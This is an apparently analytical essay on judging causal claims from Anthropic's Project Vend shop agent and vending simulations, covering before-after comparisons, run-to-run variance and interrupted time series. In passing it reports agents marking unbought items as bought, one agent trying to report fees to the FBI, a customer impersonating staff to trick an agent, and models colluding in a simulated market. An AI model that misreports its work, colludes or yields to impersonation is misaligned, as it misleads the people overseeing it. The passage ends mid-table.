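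The report does not name the deployments, so it's unclear how much of this applies to Anthropic's shop. The business name doesn't identify it either. Anthropic says that Claudius called its company "Vendings and Stuff", but that name appears in two of Andon Labs' examples, one with an agent running on Sonnet 4 and the other with an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Either several shops shared the name or one shop changed models. The statement about profit covers every agent in the network, so it must include Anthropic's shop, but we can't be certain that this shop had both Sonnet 4 and a CEO by August.

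"Meaningful" is also vague. The seven machines averaged only about $2,000 each in total sales. At a healthy margin of 20 per cent, that would be a profit of $400 per machine, which Andon Labs might not have called meaningful. Heavy losses in the spring could also have hidden a good July and August in the running total.

A cause that isn't enough on its own can still be needed. Shadish and colleagues give the example of a lighted match, which can't start a forest fire without dry leaves and oxygen but can be an essential part of the combination that does. They use the philosopher J. L. Mackie's term for such a cause, an *inus condition*, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Sonnet 4 or the CEO could have been an essential part of a combination that was completed only in September. The August statement is evidence against the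 claim that either of them could make a shop profitable alone, but it provides little evidence about what they contributed to the final result.

### What the comparison does support

Some conclusions don't depend on knowing what would have happened otherwise. The most useful one is that the phase-two package could run at a profit in those offices, in that period and with that much human help, at least as Anthropic counted profit. One example is enough to show that something is possible. The customers' boredom and the etcher are part of the conditions under which it happened, and they don't make the example less real.

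Those conditions can matter to anyone who wants to repeat the result. Shadish and colleagues describe a cancer drug, Endostatin, that shrank tumours in Judah Folkman's laboratory in Boston. Other laboratories didn't get the same result, even with drugs sent by Folkman's team, until they had visited and learned how to handle the drug. A company that copied the phase-two model, tools and prompts without a team like Andon Labs might also fail to reproduce the result. Anthropic doesn't claim much generality for its result. It jokes that a cynic might object to the international expansion of a business that "cannot yet reliably make a profit" on its most popular items.

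The comparison can also show, without a control group, that a change did not eliminate a failure, if the failure still occurs afterward. After the changes, Claudius still accepted unsupported claims and still tried to please people who were out to exploit it. Seymour Cash was already CEO when the onion contract came up, and called the idea brilliant. So a CEO running on the same model as its subordinate did not reliably stop bad contracts.

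Cash had not yet become CEO when Claudius announced that a staff member had been elected to the job, so the episode can't count as Cash's failure. Nor can one episode show how often Claudius fell for such tricks. It may have fallen for them ten times as often before, and finding out would require counting the attempts and successes in each phase.

### When an uncontrolled comparison is enough

Doctors accept some treatments without a controlled trial, and rightly so. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, begin with a child who has a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother covers the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, that is 720 periods of ten seconds without movement. To avoid dividing by zero, they count this as half a removal in 720 periods,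 and compare the two rates:

1 ÷ (0.5 / 720) = 1,440

"When are randomised trials unnecessary?" suggests trusting a before-and-after comparison when the ratio between the outcome rates in the two periods is above 10 and the probability of the result by chance is below 1 in 100. Simulations indicate that hidden confounders would have to be implausibly strong to produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. Small ratios deserve much less trust. Non-randomised studies misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, and in both cases the ratio was only about 2.

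The shop seems to pass at first. The Decoder describes the profit chart as showing heavy losses in April and May and gains in every week from October. Suppose all of the roughly nine spring weeks lost money and none of the roughly 11 weeks from October to mid-December did. If the zero losing weeks in the later period are counted as half a week, as before, the ratio of the two loss rates is 1 ÷ (0.5 / 11) = 22. If nine losing weeks had fallen at random among the 20, the chance that they would all land in the first nine is about 1 in 168,000.

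Both figures are misleading. They leave out June to September, and anyone who has seen the chart can choose a bad stretch and a good one to compare. If we count all of the roughly 25 weeks from Anthropic's first account on 27 June to its second on 18 December, and suppose six lost money, the ratio falls to about 4. The chance calculation also treats the weeks as independent, although weeks within a phase depend on one another.

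The confounders in Project Vend are also unusually easy to name, and most of them bias the comparison in the same direction. In the invented example of the four machines, adding machines that were run no better halved the share of losing weeks. If tired customers halved it again, and the etcher and the new merchandise together halved it a third time, the combined ratio would be 8 without any improvement in the agent. These halvings are only illustrative, but they show why the usual threshold gives less protection when several confounders act at once.

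Glasziou and colleagues trust a before-and-after comparison most when the response is rapid and the background is stable, as with the bead. A shop's profit fluctuates from week to week, and the improvement took months, during which the builders kept changing things. This case is closer to asthma or migraine, for which Glasziou and colleagues say randomisation is usually necessary unless the effect is very large.

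Parts of the shop do resemble the bead. Andon Labs' agents used to see only the names of Slack users, so a customer could copy an Andon Labs employee's profile, pass for that employee and negotiate for $5 MacBooks. Suppose that this trick had worked every time somebody tried it, and that it never worked again after Andon Labs showed the agents a unique identifier for each user. We would hardly need a control group to credit the identifier. Payment links, which let Claudius collect money before ordering, could have the same kind of direct effect on unpaid orders. Profit combines hundreds of such effects, so it is a poor measure for detecting any one of them.

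Even a comparison that passes the test has a limited scope. Glasziou and colleagues are satisfied that fundoplication, an operation for severe heartburn, works, because it cut the share of patients with abnormal test results from 95 to 5 per cent. But they say randomised trials are needed to establish whether it works better than drugs or another operation. Similarly, a dramatic enough change in the shop could have proved that the whole package worked without showing whether a new model or a CEO was the better choice.

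### Whether the numbers speak for themselves

Anthropic writes that, compared with phase one, "the numbers largely speak for themselves". This is fair as a description, since the shop went from losing money to making money. Anthropic also says in its introduction that the changes "did make Claudius's shop more successful", but in a chart caption it says only that they "seem to have" done so.

Taken together, the changes probably did improve the shop's results. Claudius used to quote prices without finding out what things cost, and checking first removes a direct cause of losses. Regression to the mean could have shrunk the losses but is unlikely to have turned them into steady gains, and tired customers don't explain why Claudius became more reliable at finding products. We can't tell how large the effect was, because we have no estimate of how much each rival explanation contributed.

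The chart of weekly profits cannot separate the effects of the individual components. Anthropic calls the rule about checking prices and delivery times one of the most impactful changes, thinks that Clothius succeeded partly because its role was separate from Claudius's, and suspects that the business may have made money "in spite of the CEO". These may be good judgements, but they come from watching the agents every day, not from the chart. The weekly profits would look the same if the CEO had been the main cause of the recovery. Backlund says of the CEO arrangement in the Latent Space interview that Andon Labs has "almost explored this too little" and has only an intuition about how it worked with earlier models.

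It would be unfair to blame Project Vend for this. Anthropic calls it a "free-form experiment" and says that it set up the shop partly because simulations can't reproduce the variety of situations that an autonomous agent meets. Someone with that aim should fix a bad prompt as soon as it causes trouble, not keep it for three months to get a clean estimate of its effect. The shop ran into situations that few people would have thought to test for, including ones involving onion futures and a human CEO. The difficulty arises only when readers use the record to decide which component to pay for.

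### Petersson's claim about human managers

By June 2026 the claims had become stronger. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson told the business magazine *Fortune* at a conference for chief operating officers that after six months the vending machine was doing so well that it became "a bit boring". After a year, he said, he didn't think humans could do much better.

This design is weaker than the before-and-after comparison. Campbell and Stanley call it a *one-shot case study*, written X O, in which the investigator observes one group once, after treatment, and compares it with a general impression of what would have happened without the treatment. They think such studies have almost no scientific value. Petersson compares the AI only with his impression of a human manager, and he gives no figures for either. His claim is also about a ceiling, so he needs an idea of what a good human manager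 could achieve, not just an average one.

A shop may also be profitable because its customers have stopped attacking it, and "boring" would be a natural word for that. Petersson treats the boredom as a result of the AI's success, but it could equally be one of the causes. A fair comparison would also count the time staff spent checking and rescuing the AI against it, since a human manager would not have needed someone to explain that a car can't be sold for $1.

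His other remarks at the conference limit the claim. He said that AI does best in simple operations, that the vending machine is the best case, and that an agent gets overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things at once. *Fortune*'s staff had just seen this happen with Vendo, an agent that was buying supplies for the conference. It lost track of several orders, marked items as bought when they weren't, and then rushed to order everything the night before.

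There is still a reasonable case for Petersson's view, though he heads a company whose business depends on whether it is right. He sees accounts that outsiders don't, and skill may make little difference in running an office fridge. With sales as small as those of August 2025, even a few paid hours a week could cost more than a skilled manager would add in profit. That would make the AI cheaper than a human but not necessarily as good at the job, and Petersson doesn't distinguish the two in his remark.

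Petersson advised large companies to build a "shadow copy" of themselves, run by an AI alongside the real organisation, and to look for where it fails. Andon Labs could test his own claim in a similar way, by having a human manager run one of its machines during the same weeks that Claudius runs another, with the same stock budget and the same kind of customers.

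## How far two runs of the same set-up differ

Suppose Andon Labs ran that contest and the human's machine earned $300 more than Claudius's. Before we credit the human, we need to know how far apart the two machines would have finished if Claudius had run both. If identical shops often finish $500 apart, a $300 gap is almost no evidence that the human did better. The same applies to the two phases of Project Vend. A difference between them is evidence of a better set-up only if it is larger than the differences that often arise between runs of the same set-up.

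### Variation inside a run and between runs

A shop's accounts show how much its profit varies from week to week (*within-run variation*), but not how much profit would vary if the whole run were repeated (*between-run variation*). The two can be very different because some early chance events affect every later week.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so if an employee asks Claudius for a discount in the first week, it might agree in one run and refuse in another. If it agrees and she mentions it on Slack, her colleagues will ask too, and within a month the discount is a custom that costs the shop money every week. If it refuses, the custom may never start. The shop's accounts could be equally steady in both runs, but at different levels. A bad purchase can also have lasting effects, because a shop that has spent its cash on goods nobody wants can't buy the goods people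 do want.

We can write the profit of week w in run r as

profit = μ + b(r) + e(r, w)

Here μ is the average for the set-up over all the runs it might have had, b(r) is the amount by which this run is better or worse than that average, and e(r, w) is the week's own luck. Let τ be the standard deviation of b and σ that of e. If two runs of the same set-up last W weeks each, the difference between their average weekly profits has a standard deviation of

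√(2τ² + 2σ²/W)

(This treats the weekly luck as independent from week to week, which is optimistic for a real shop.)

With invented values of τ = $60, σ = $100 and W = 25, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $89, so they will differ by up to about $175 in 95 per cent of cases. An analyst who has only the weekly accounts can estimate σ but not τ. Leaving τ out gives a range of only $55, so a difference of $100 between phases would look like proof of a change. Doubling both runs to 50 weeks reduces the true range only from $175 to $171, because extra weeks reduce only the contribution of σ.

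### Five attempts at the same vending machine

Estimating τ requires restarting the same set-up several times, which is much easier in a simulation than in an office. The closest simulation to Project Vend is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), whose code Andon Labs reused for the first shop. It gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent ordered stock by email, with another model writing the suppliers' replies, and directed a second agent that filled the machine and collected the cash. A formula calculated sales from prices, weekday, season and weather, with some random noise. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price.

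Each model had five runs. The averages hide a lot:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Runs that ended above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 1 of 5 |
| Human | $844.05 | $844.05 | 1 of 1 |

Backlund and Petersson show the standard deviations only as shaded bands on charts, but we can work out a minimum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its five runs total about $11,090. Two ended between $476 and $500, so the other three averaged about $3,375. Even if those three were identical, the standard deviation would be about $1,580, and any difference between them would make it larger.

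Five runs make ten possible pairs, and six of those pair a success with a failure, with an average gap of about $2,900. Someone who ran this agent twice and labelled the runs "phase one" and "phase two" would therefore have had a better than even chance of seeing a large change, even though the set-up was the same. This is relevant to Project Vend, whose first shop used the next version of the same model.

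The failures mostly began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent tried to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent decided that the business had failed, announced its closure and tried to report the continuing $2 fees to the FBI. The same mistake started the trouble in the worst o3-mini run. Later in that run, the agent started describing its actions in plain text instead of calling its tools, and it did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, but in one Gemini 2.0 Flash run the agent gave up, realised more than 800 messages later that its goods had arrived, and then made some sales.

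Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini under different conditions, with five runs of each, and the results show what a noisy comparison can detect. Raising the daily fee from $2 to $5 ended every run before day 100, which is unlikely to be luck. Raising the starting balance from $500 to $2,500 slightly increased unit sales, but the runs varied too much for a clear conclusion. Lowering the balance to $100 cut sales significantly, which supports the idea that an early shortage of cash does lasting damage.

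The human result has the same weakness as Project Vend. One person played once, for five hours, and afterwards thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they repeated the task. That is plausible, since a person would probably check for a late delivery again, but no second attempt tested it.

### Newer models and larger simulations

More recently, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave figures for the spread between runs. Its agents managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The simulation based customer demand on a real vending company's sales records. Each of five models had three runs, and for comparison a fixed rule ordered stock according to recent sales. The score was final net assets, which include the starting money, so the last column of this table divides the standard deviation by the average gain rather than the average score.

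| Manager | Average net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation between runs | As a share of net assets | As a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 34.09 | 11% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 16.70 | 11% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 27.20 | 20% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 11.33 | 11% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 41.75 | 46% | 81% |
| Fixed rule | 208.73 | 2.26 | 1% | 1% |

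All 15 model runs used the same random seed, the number that determines a simulator's random draws, while the fixed rule ran with three different seeds. The fixed rule's result varied by only about 1 per cent across its seeds, but the models' results varied by 11 to 46 per cent even though their markets began the same. Most of this spread seems to come from the agents' own decisions, although an agent that reacts more strongly to events than a fixed rule could also be more sensitive to the random draws.

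These standard deviations are rough because each comes from only three runs. If results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, measured at 11 per cent, that range runs from 6 per cent to nearly 70. Large differences can still show up in samples this small. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the fixed rule, and none of the other 12 model runs did.

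Small samples are normal in this field because year-long simulations are expensive. *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates a year of online selling, has 48 runs across eight models and two agent frameworks, or three per combination if they were divided evenly. Fan, Shen and colleagues (*E-Commerce Bench*, 2026) ran 18 models five times each through a year of managing up to four online stores. Four of the models went bankrupt in some runs but not others.

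Fan and colleagues designed their market so that customers and suppliers follow fixed rules, and they conclude that differences in outcome come from the agent rather than from chance. This is right about the market but could mislead someone comparing set-ups, because the agent itself behaves randomly. If the same model with the same instructions goes bankrupt in one run and survives the next, that difference is chance for the purpose of comparing set-ups.

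Agents are also inconsistent on much shorter tasks. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* scores 13 agents on whether repeated attempts at the same customer-service task end the same way, and the scores range from 0.31 to 0.77. The agent with the lowest score solved 65 per cent of the tasks, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee repeatable results. An agent that solved 32 per cent had the second-highest score, 0.69, because always failing a task also counts as consistent. A shop agent handles hundreds of such requests in a row, and each result affects the stock, cash and expectations that the next one starts from.

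### How large a gap has to be

*Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to the first simulation, lasts a simulated year, again starts the agent with $500 and scores its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478.16 over five runs, $1,639 more than the $3,838.74 average of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in phase two of the real shop.

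Whether this gap means anything depends on the standard deviation between runs, s, which can't be calculated from the averages. In 95 per cent of cases, two single runs of an identical set-up will differ by up to 1.96 × √2 × s, and two averages of five runs each will differ by up to 1.96 × √(2/5) × s. If s is $1,500, a little below the minimum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the older simulation, these limits are about $4,160 and $1,860.

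We can also use the spreads from *AutoVend*. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about $4,160 on average above their starting $500. We multiplied that gain by the shares in the last column of the *AutoVend* table to get the other rows here.

| Assumed standard deviation | Source of the assumption | Range for two single runs | Range for two five-run averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $530 | GPT-6.1 Sol's share | $1,460 | $650 |
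| $750 | Claude Sonnet 5.5's share | $2,070 | $930 |
| $1,200 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's share | $3,340 | $1,490 |
| $1,500 | Round figure | $4,160 | $1,860 |
| $3,370 | Kimi K3's share | $9,340 | $4,180 |

With five runs each, a gap of $1,639 is larger than chance would usually produce if the standard deviation is below about $1,320. If it is $1,500, it takes seven runs each for the gap to exceed the range expected from chance, and then only slightly. The phases of a real shop provide only one run each, so the same gap would be convincing only in the first row. These ranges assume that results follow a bell curve. When runs split into successes and early collapses, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did, small samples are less reliable than the formula suggests.

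Newer models earn more, but their scores don't settle how far two runs of the same set-up differ. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. That test placed three models' machines on the same street and let the agents email one another about prices, so it isn't comparable with the solo scores. The average still suggests that a standard deviation in dollars goes out of date quickly. If an agent earned that much with the same relative spread as Claude Sonnet 5.5, its standard deviation would be about $1,900.

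### Why a real shop's spread may be different

Simulated customers are much more predictable than Anthropic's employees. In *Vending-Bench* and *AutoVend*, a formula determines how customers respond to prices and stock, so they can't start a craze for tungsten or tell each other that Claudius gives in to repeated requests. Real customers also phrase the same request in many ways, and Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) find in *Consistency as a Testable Property* that minor variations in a task can make an agent's whole strategy break down. These differences suggest that a real shop varies more between runs than a simulated one.

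The variation between runs also depends on the shop's scale. *AutoVend*'s market luck averages out over 20 machines with mostly separate demand. For a single office fridge, the fixed rule's variation of 1 per cent might be four or five times larger.

Human help, by contrast, reduces the spread. In *Vending-Bench*, an agent that had stopped working received only an automatic message telling it to continue, and could go on failing for hundreds of messages. Andon Labs' staff would have noticed an empty fridge and told Claudius that the delivery had arrived. The total collapses that account for much of the simulated spread are therefore less likely in an office. We don't know which influence is stronger, so we can use a simulator's figure as a sign that a gap may be noise, but we can't subtract it from the real shop's results.

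Bad luck is a weak explanation for phase one's losses. If phase one had been an unlucky run of a set-up that usually did well, some of the other real machines that Andon Labs had by August 2025 should have been making a meaningful profit, and none was. This is only a little evidence, because machines with different models and customers aren't true repeats.

The profits of phase two are harder to check in this way. The machines in three cities are at best partial repeats, because they shared an owner, a set-up and probably some habits, and an accident in one could spread to the others through the agents' notes. If Anthropic published profit by city, similar results in all three would make a single lucky run less likely, while one very profitable site and two weak ones would make it a serious possibility.

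## Estimating the effect of one change from the weekly record

We can't repeat phase one from the spring of 2025 to see how it would end a second time, so we have to estimate the effect of a change from the shop's record. A weekly record shows the trend in profit before the change as well as the averages before and after it, so we can compare the new weeks with a continuation of the old trend.

This comparison is an interrupted time series. *Impact of China's zero mark-up drug policy on drug cost* traces the method to a 1975 paper by the statisticians Box and Tiao and says it is meant to separate an intervention's effect from a long-term trend. Analysts mostly use a version called *segmented regression*, which fits one straight line to the weeks before a change and another to the weeks after it.

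### The model and its terms

Y_t = b0 + b1 t + b2 D_t + b3 (t − T) D_t + e_t

Y_t is the shop's profit in week t, counting from the start of the record, and T is the first week of the new set-up. D_t is 0 in every week before T and 1 from T onwards. The old line starts at b0 and changes by b1 a week. The jump at the change is b2, the gap in week T between the new line and the old line extended to that week. The change in slope is b3, so a shop that was gaining b1 a week gains b1 + b3 afterwards. The error e_t is the difference between actual profit in week t and the line's value for that week.

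The model's counterfactual is the pre-change trend line extended forward, b0 + b1 t, and its estimate of the effect in week t is b2 + b3 (t − T). If b2 is $100 and b3 is $10, the estimated effect is $100 in the first week of the change and $150 five weeks later.

The subtraction of T is easy to leave out. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), printed the last term without it, and a *Corrigendum* (2020) corrected the equation. Both versions give the same two lines, but without the subtraction b2 is the gap between them at week 0, before the record begins. In the example above, with the change in week 21, b2 would be −$110, and a reader who took it for the jump would think that a helpful change had done harm.

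An analyst can drop b3 to model a pure jump, drop b2 to model a gradual improvement, or add a delay. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend choosing the shape before looking at the results, based on how the change is supposed to work, because picking the shape that fits best makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. Payment links should cause a jump, since they stop unpaid orders from the first day. A customer database is more likely to change the slope, because it becomes more useful as Claudius fills it.

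### What must hold for the estimate to be causal

The tutorial's example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places. Lopez Bernal and colleagues use 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events to estimate that the ban cut these admissions by 11 per cent. The case suits the method because the ban began throughout the country on one day, 10 January 2005, and its effect on the heart should appear quickly. But a new diagnostic test had been spreading through Italian hospitals since 2000 and may have affected the number of cases doctors recorded.

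b2 and b3 measure the effect of a change to the shop only if the old trend is a good guide to what would have happened without the change. This is doubtful for a shop in trouble. If weekly losses had grown by $10 each week through the spring, the old trend would predict weekly losses $260 larger after another six months. Somebody would have closed or fixed the shop long before then, so comparing against that prediction would make almost any real shop look good.

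The estimate assumes that nothing else affecting profit changed in week T. *Evaluating the impact of the National Health Insurance Fund oncology benefits package*, a study of cancer care in Nairobi, states this condition strictly, saying the analysis is valid only if the intervention was the only thing that changed at that time. Gradual confounders bias the estimate less. If Anthropic's employees had been tiring of haggling at a steady pace since March, the resulting improvement would already be part of b1 and would not be attributed to the change. This is an advantage over comparing the averages before and after the change, but it disappears if interest in haggling dropped suddenly or only began to fade in the autumn.

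The date of the change must not depend on the latest results, as it does when builders step in after a bad week, because the model is very sensitive to the last weeks before T. With 20 weeks before the change, the last one has a weight of one fifth in the projected level at the change, compared with one twentieth in a plain average. If that week was $300 worse than usual by bad luck, the counterfactual is $60 too low in week 21. The bad week also tilts the fitted line, so the error grows to $141 by week 40, and a useless change appears to bring a growing benefit.

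The shop must also count profit the same way throughout, and the weeks after T must belong to the new set-up. At first the shop is still selling stock bought under the old set-up. An analyst can leave out those weeks if they fix the number of weeks in advance.

### Why 20 weeks are worth fewer than seven

Suppose weekly profit has a standard deviation of $150, and the record has 20 weeks on each side of the change. That is about as long as Anthropic's chart, which runs from March to mid-December. If the weeks were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a *standard error* (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of

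150 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ $47

The *power* of an analysis is its chance of detecting a real effect. At the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, 80 per cent power requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is $133 a week.

A shop's weeks are not independent, since discounts and unsold stock carry over from one to the next. Let ρ be the correlation between adjacent weeks. In the simplest model, the error in one week is ρ times the previous week's error plus some fresh noise, and n weeks carry about as much information about the average as

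n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 20 weeks are worth 20 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 6.7. The standard error rises to 150 × √(2/6.7), about $82, and the smallest effect with 80 per cent power rises to about $230. The formula is a rule for long records. An exact calculation for two blocks of 20 weeks gives a slightly lower standard error of $78.

The CEO's revenue target of $15,000 for a quarter is about $1,154 a week, which would bring in $231 of weekly profit at a 20 per cent margin. Under these assumptions, an analyst could reliably detect a change only if it were worth at least as much as the shop's entire target profit.

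Smaller effects would usually go undetected. A change truly worth $150 a week would reach significance about 45 per cent of the time, so a null result would be weak evidence against it. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* gives the same warning about underpowered studies in general. Only estimates above about $161 are significant, so a change worth $100 can reach significance only if the record overstates its effect by more than half. All of these figures leave out between-run variation, which can't be estimated from a single record.

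Allowing for a trend makes the estimate less precise, because the two lines are least certain at their ends, where the model measures the jump. With the same 40 weeks, the standard error of b2 is about $95 if the weeks are independent and about $141 if the correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, the smallest jump detectable with 80 per cent power is about $394. An analyst can avoid this loss of precision by assuming that the old shop's profit was flat, but must then defend the assumption.

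A correlation of 0.5 is high but not unusual. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, reanalysed 190 published series, mostly from public health. Using the method they consider most reliable for short series, they found a median correlation of 0.20, with the middle half between −0.01 and 0.54. If the shop's correlation were 0.2, its 20 weeks would give as much information as about 13 independent weeks, and the smallest effect detectable with 80 per cent power would be about $163.

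A short record gives a poor estimate of the correlation between weeks. With fewer than about 12 data points, all the methods that Turner and colleagues used to estimate correlation tended to give negative values, so the analyst of a ten-week phase would probably conclude that the weeks were independent and then be too confident about everything else. The six methods they compared also disagreed on statistical significance in 4 to 25 per cent of the series, depending on the pair, so it's best to name the method in advance along with the shape of the effect.

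There is no agreed minimum length for a weekly record. The Nairobi study cites one recommendation of three points on each side of the change and another of 50 points in total. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, found that an effect must be larger to be detected if the series is shorter or the change comes early or late. If the change came after five of the 40 weeks instead of halfway, the standard error, assuming independent weeks, would be $72 instead of $47.

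### Changes made together, or nearly so

Suppose that the builders install a customer database and a CEO. To estimate both effects, we give each change its own indicator, D_t for the database and C_t for the CEO:

Y_t = b0 + b1 t + b2 D_t + c2 C_t + e_t

If both arrive in the same week, D_t and C_t are equal in every week of the record, and the last two effects merge into (b2 + c2) D_t. We can estimate the sum from the data, but not how it splits between the two changes. A total of $100 could come from a database that adds $150 and a CEO who subtracts $50, or from a database that subtracts $100 and a CEO who adds $200. A longer record wouldn't help, because every additional week would include both changes.

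When the CEO arrives two weeks after the database, only those two weeks show the database working without the CEO. The table uses the same $150 standard deviation and 0.5 correlation, and its values are calculated exactly for a comparison of averages.

| Weeks with only the first change | Standard error of its effect | Smallest effect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $78 | $218 |
| 3 | $125 | $350 |
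| 2 | $135 | $379 |
| 0 | Cannot be estimated | Cannot be estimated |

The total effect of the two changes is still fairly well measured, because many weeks come before both or after both. Errors in their separate estimates therefore offset each other. If two lucky weeks make the database look $200 better than it is, the CEO will look about $200 worse. Two weekly points are too few to estimate a slope reliably, because a line fits any two points exactly and leaves no residuals for estimating the noise.

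Studies that successfully separate the effects of two changes tend to have far more time between them. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* (2026) examines chickenpox in a Chinese city where a second vaccine dose began in July 2014 and pandemic restrictions in January 2020. Even with 66 months between the two, the estimated immediate effect of the second dose was imprecise, at 0.75 fewer monthly cases per 100,000 people (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 1.40).

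Anthropic changed its shop much more often. The 11 known changes to tools, instructions and management and the two model upgrades would average about one every two weeks if spread evenly over the 25 weeks between Anthropic's two accounts. An analyst would do better to treat a cluster of changes as one package, leave out the weeks when the builders were introducing it, and make no claim about the effect of any single change in it.

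### Four checks, cheapest first

An estimate can look convincing and still be wrong, so the next step is to try to disprove it. The first three checks need only the shop's own records.

An analyst can start by testing false change dates, using only the weeks before the real change. For each possible date in those weeks, the analyst pretends that something happened and estimates its "effect". If these dates often produce effects as large as the real one, the real one is probably noise or a misfitting trend. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, suggest a similar exercise for learning how large an effect would have to be to stand out.

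With 20 old weeks and at least five on each side of the false date, there are 11 false dates to try. The estimate for the real date should also use five weeks on each side, so that it is no less noisy than the others. Even if it is larger than all 11, it would rank first of 12 by luck about 8 per cent of the time if every date were equally likely to rank first. That figure is only a rough guide, because the windows overlap and nobody chose the real date at random.

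The next step is to look at an outcome that the change should not affect. Payment links are for special orders, so they should not raise sales of canned drinks from the fridge. If drinks profits jump in the same week, the cause is more likely to be a busier office or a new shelf. Drinks are a less reliable check on the effect of Clothius, the merchandise agent, because Anthropic thinks Clothius helped partly by leaving Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. A rise in drinks profits could therefore be part of Clothius's effect.

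The analyst should then estimate again without the largest transaction. If a purchase like the tungsten cubes lost $1,600 during 20 weeks under the old set-up, it lowered the average for those weeks by $80, about one standard error in the earlier example. If the loss fell in the last of those weeks, a model with a trend would put the counterfactual for the week of the change $320 too low. The analyst has to remove later sales of the same cubes along with the purchase, and should run the same test on the largest gain under the new set-up.

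If the estimated effect disappears when the cube purchases are excluded, it may still be real, because the new set-up may prevent such purchases. But the only evidence for it is then that one event didn't happen again. Publishing the estimates with and without the cubes lets readers see how much the result depends on that event.

The last check is to compare the shop with a record from somewhere that did not receive the change. If the shop's weekly profit rises by $100 and profit at a machine without the change rises by $60 over the same weeks, the estimated effect is $40. This method, *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both profits would have risen or fallen by the same amount without the change. It accounts for events such as a holiday or a busy season, whose effects can't be removed using the shop's own records alone.

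### Building a counterfactual from several series

A weighted average of several untouched units, called a *synthetic control*, may follow the shop better than a single comparison machine. In the original version, by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues, the weights cannot be negative, must add up to one, and are chosen so that the mixture resembles the treated unit before the change. For example, a mixture that is 60 per cent one office's vending machine and 40 per cent another's might have followed Claudius's profits closely through the spring. Its profits after the change would then estimate what Claudius would have earned without it. *Practice facilitation to implement stepped care for unhealthy alcohol use*, the plan for a 2026 clinical study, notes that the strength of such an inference depends mainly on how well the mixture matches the treated unit before the change, and less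 on the number of units in the mixture.

Brodersen and his co-authors, who worked at Google, developed a more flexible version called a *Bayesian structural time series*. Its simplest form is

Y_t = m_t + β1 x1_t + β2 x2_t + … + e_t

m_(t+1) = m_t + u_t

The x terms are the comparison series, such as the number of people in the office each week, and each β measures how strongly its series is linked to the shop's profit. The level m_t can drift a little each week by a random amount u_t, whereas segmented regression assumes the old trend is a straight line. The model estimates the links and the usual amount of drift from the weeks before the change. It then predicts profit in the weeks after the change, using the comparison series but not the shop's own results from those weeks. The estimated effect is actual profit minus predicted profit.

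The model is called Bayesian because it begins with prior assumptions, including one that most of the candidate series are irrelevant. It averages over many possible combinations of these series and gives a range of predictions instead of a single line. The range widens with time because a forecast of the old shop's sixth month is less reliable than a forecast of its first week.

Brodersen and colleagues tested the method on a six-week advertising campaign that ran in 95 of 190 American regions, chosen at random. A conventional analysis of the experiment estimated 84,700 extra clicks. Their model, which treated the advertised regions as a single unit and the others as comparison series, estimated 88,400. When they replaced the comparison regions with public data on web searches related to the advertiser's industry, the estimate was 85,900. They also applied the model to the regions without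 advertising, a false-treatment test like the one with false dates, and found no significant effect.

This is encouraging for anyone without a control shop, but a vending machine is a harder case. The campaign raised clicks by about a fifth, and the comparison series had followed the clicks closely beforehand. In the team's simulations, the model usually detected a 25 per cent effect but missed effects of 1 per cent or less about nine times in ten. Its accuracy also fell sharply when the simulated links between the series began to drift faster 90 days after the change.

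Adding up weekly effects makes sense for a flow such as profit but not for a stock such as net value, the measure in Anthropic's phase-one chart, because each week's net value already includes the effects of earlier weeks.

A comparison series for an office shop must follow the same influences as the shop and be untouched by the change itself.

| Possible series | What it would capture | Main weakness |
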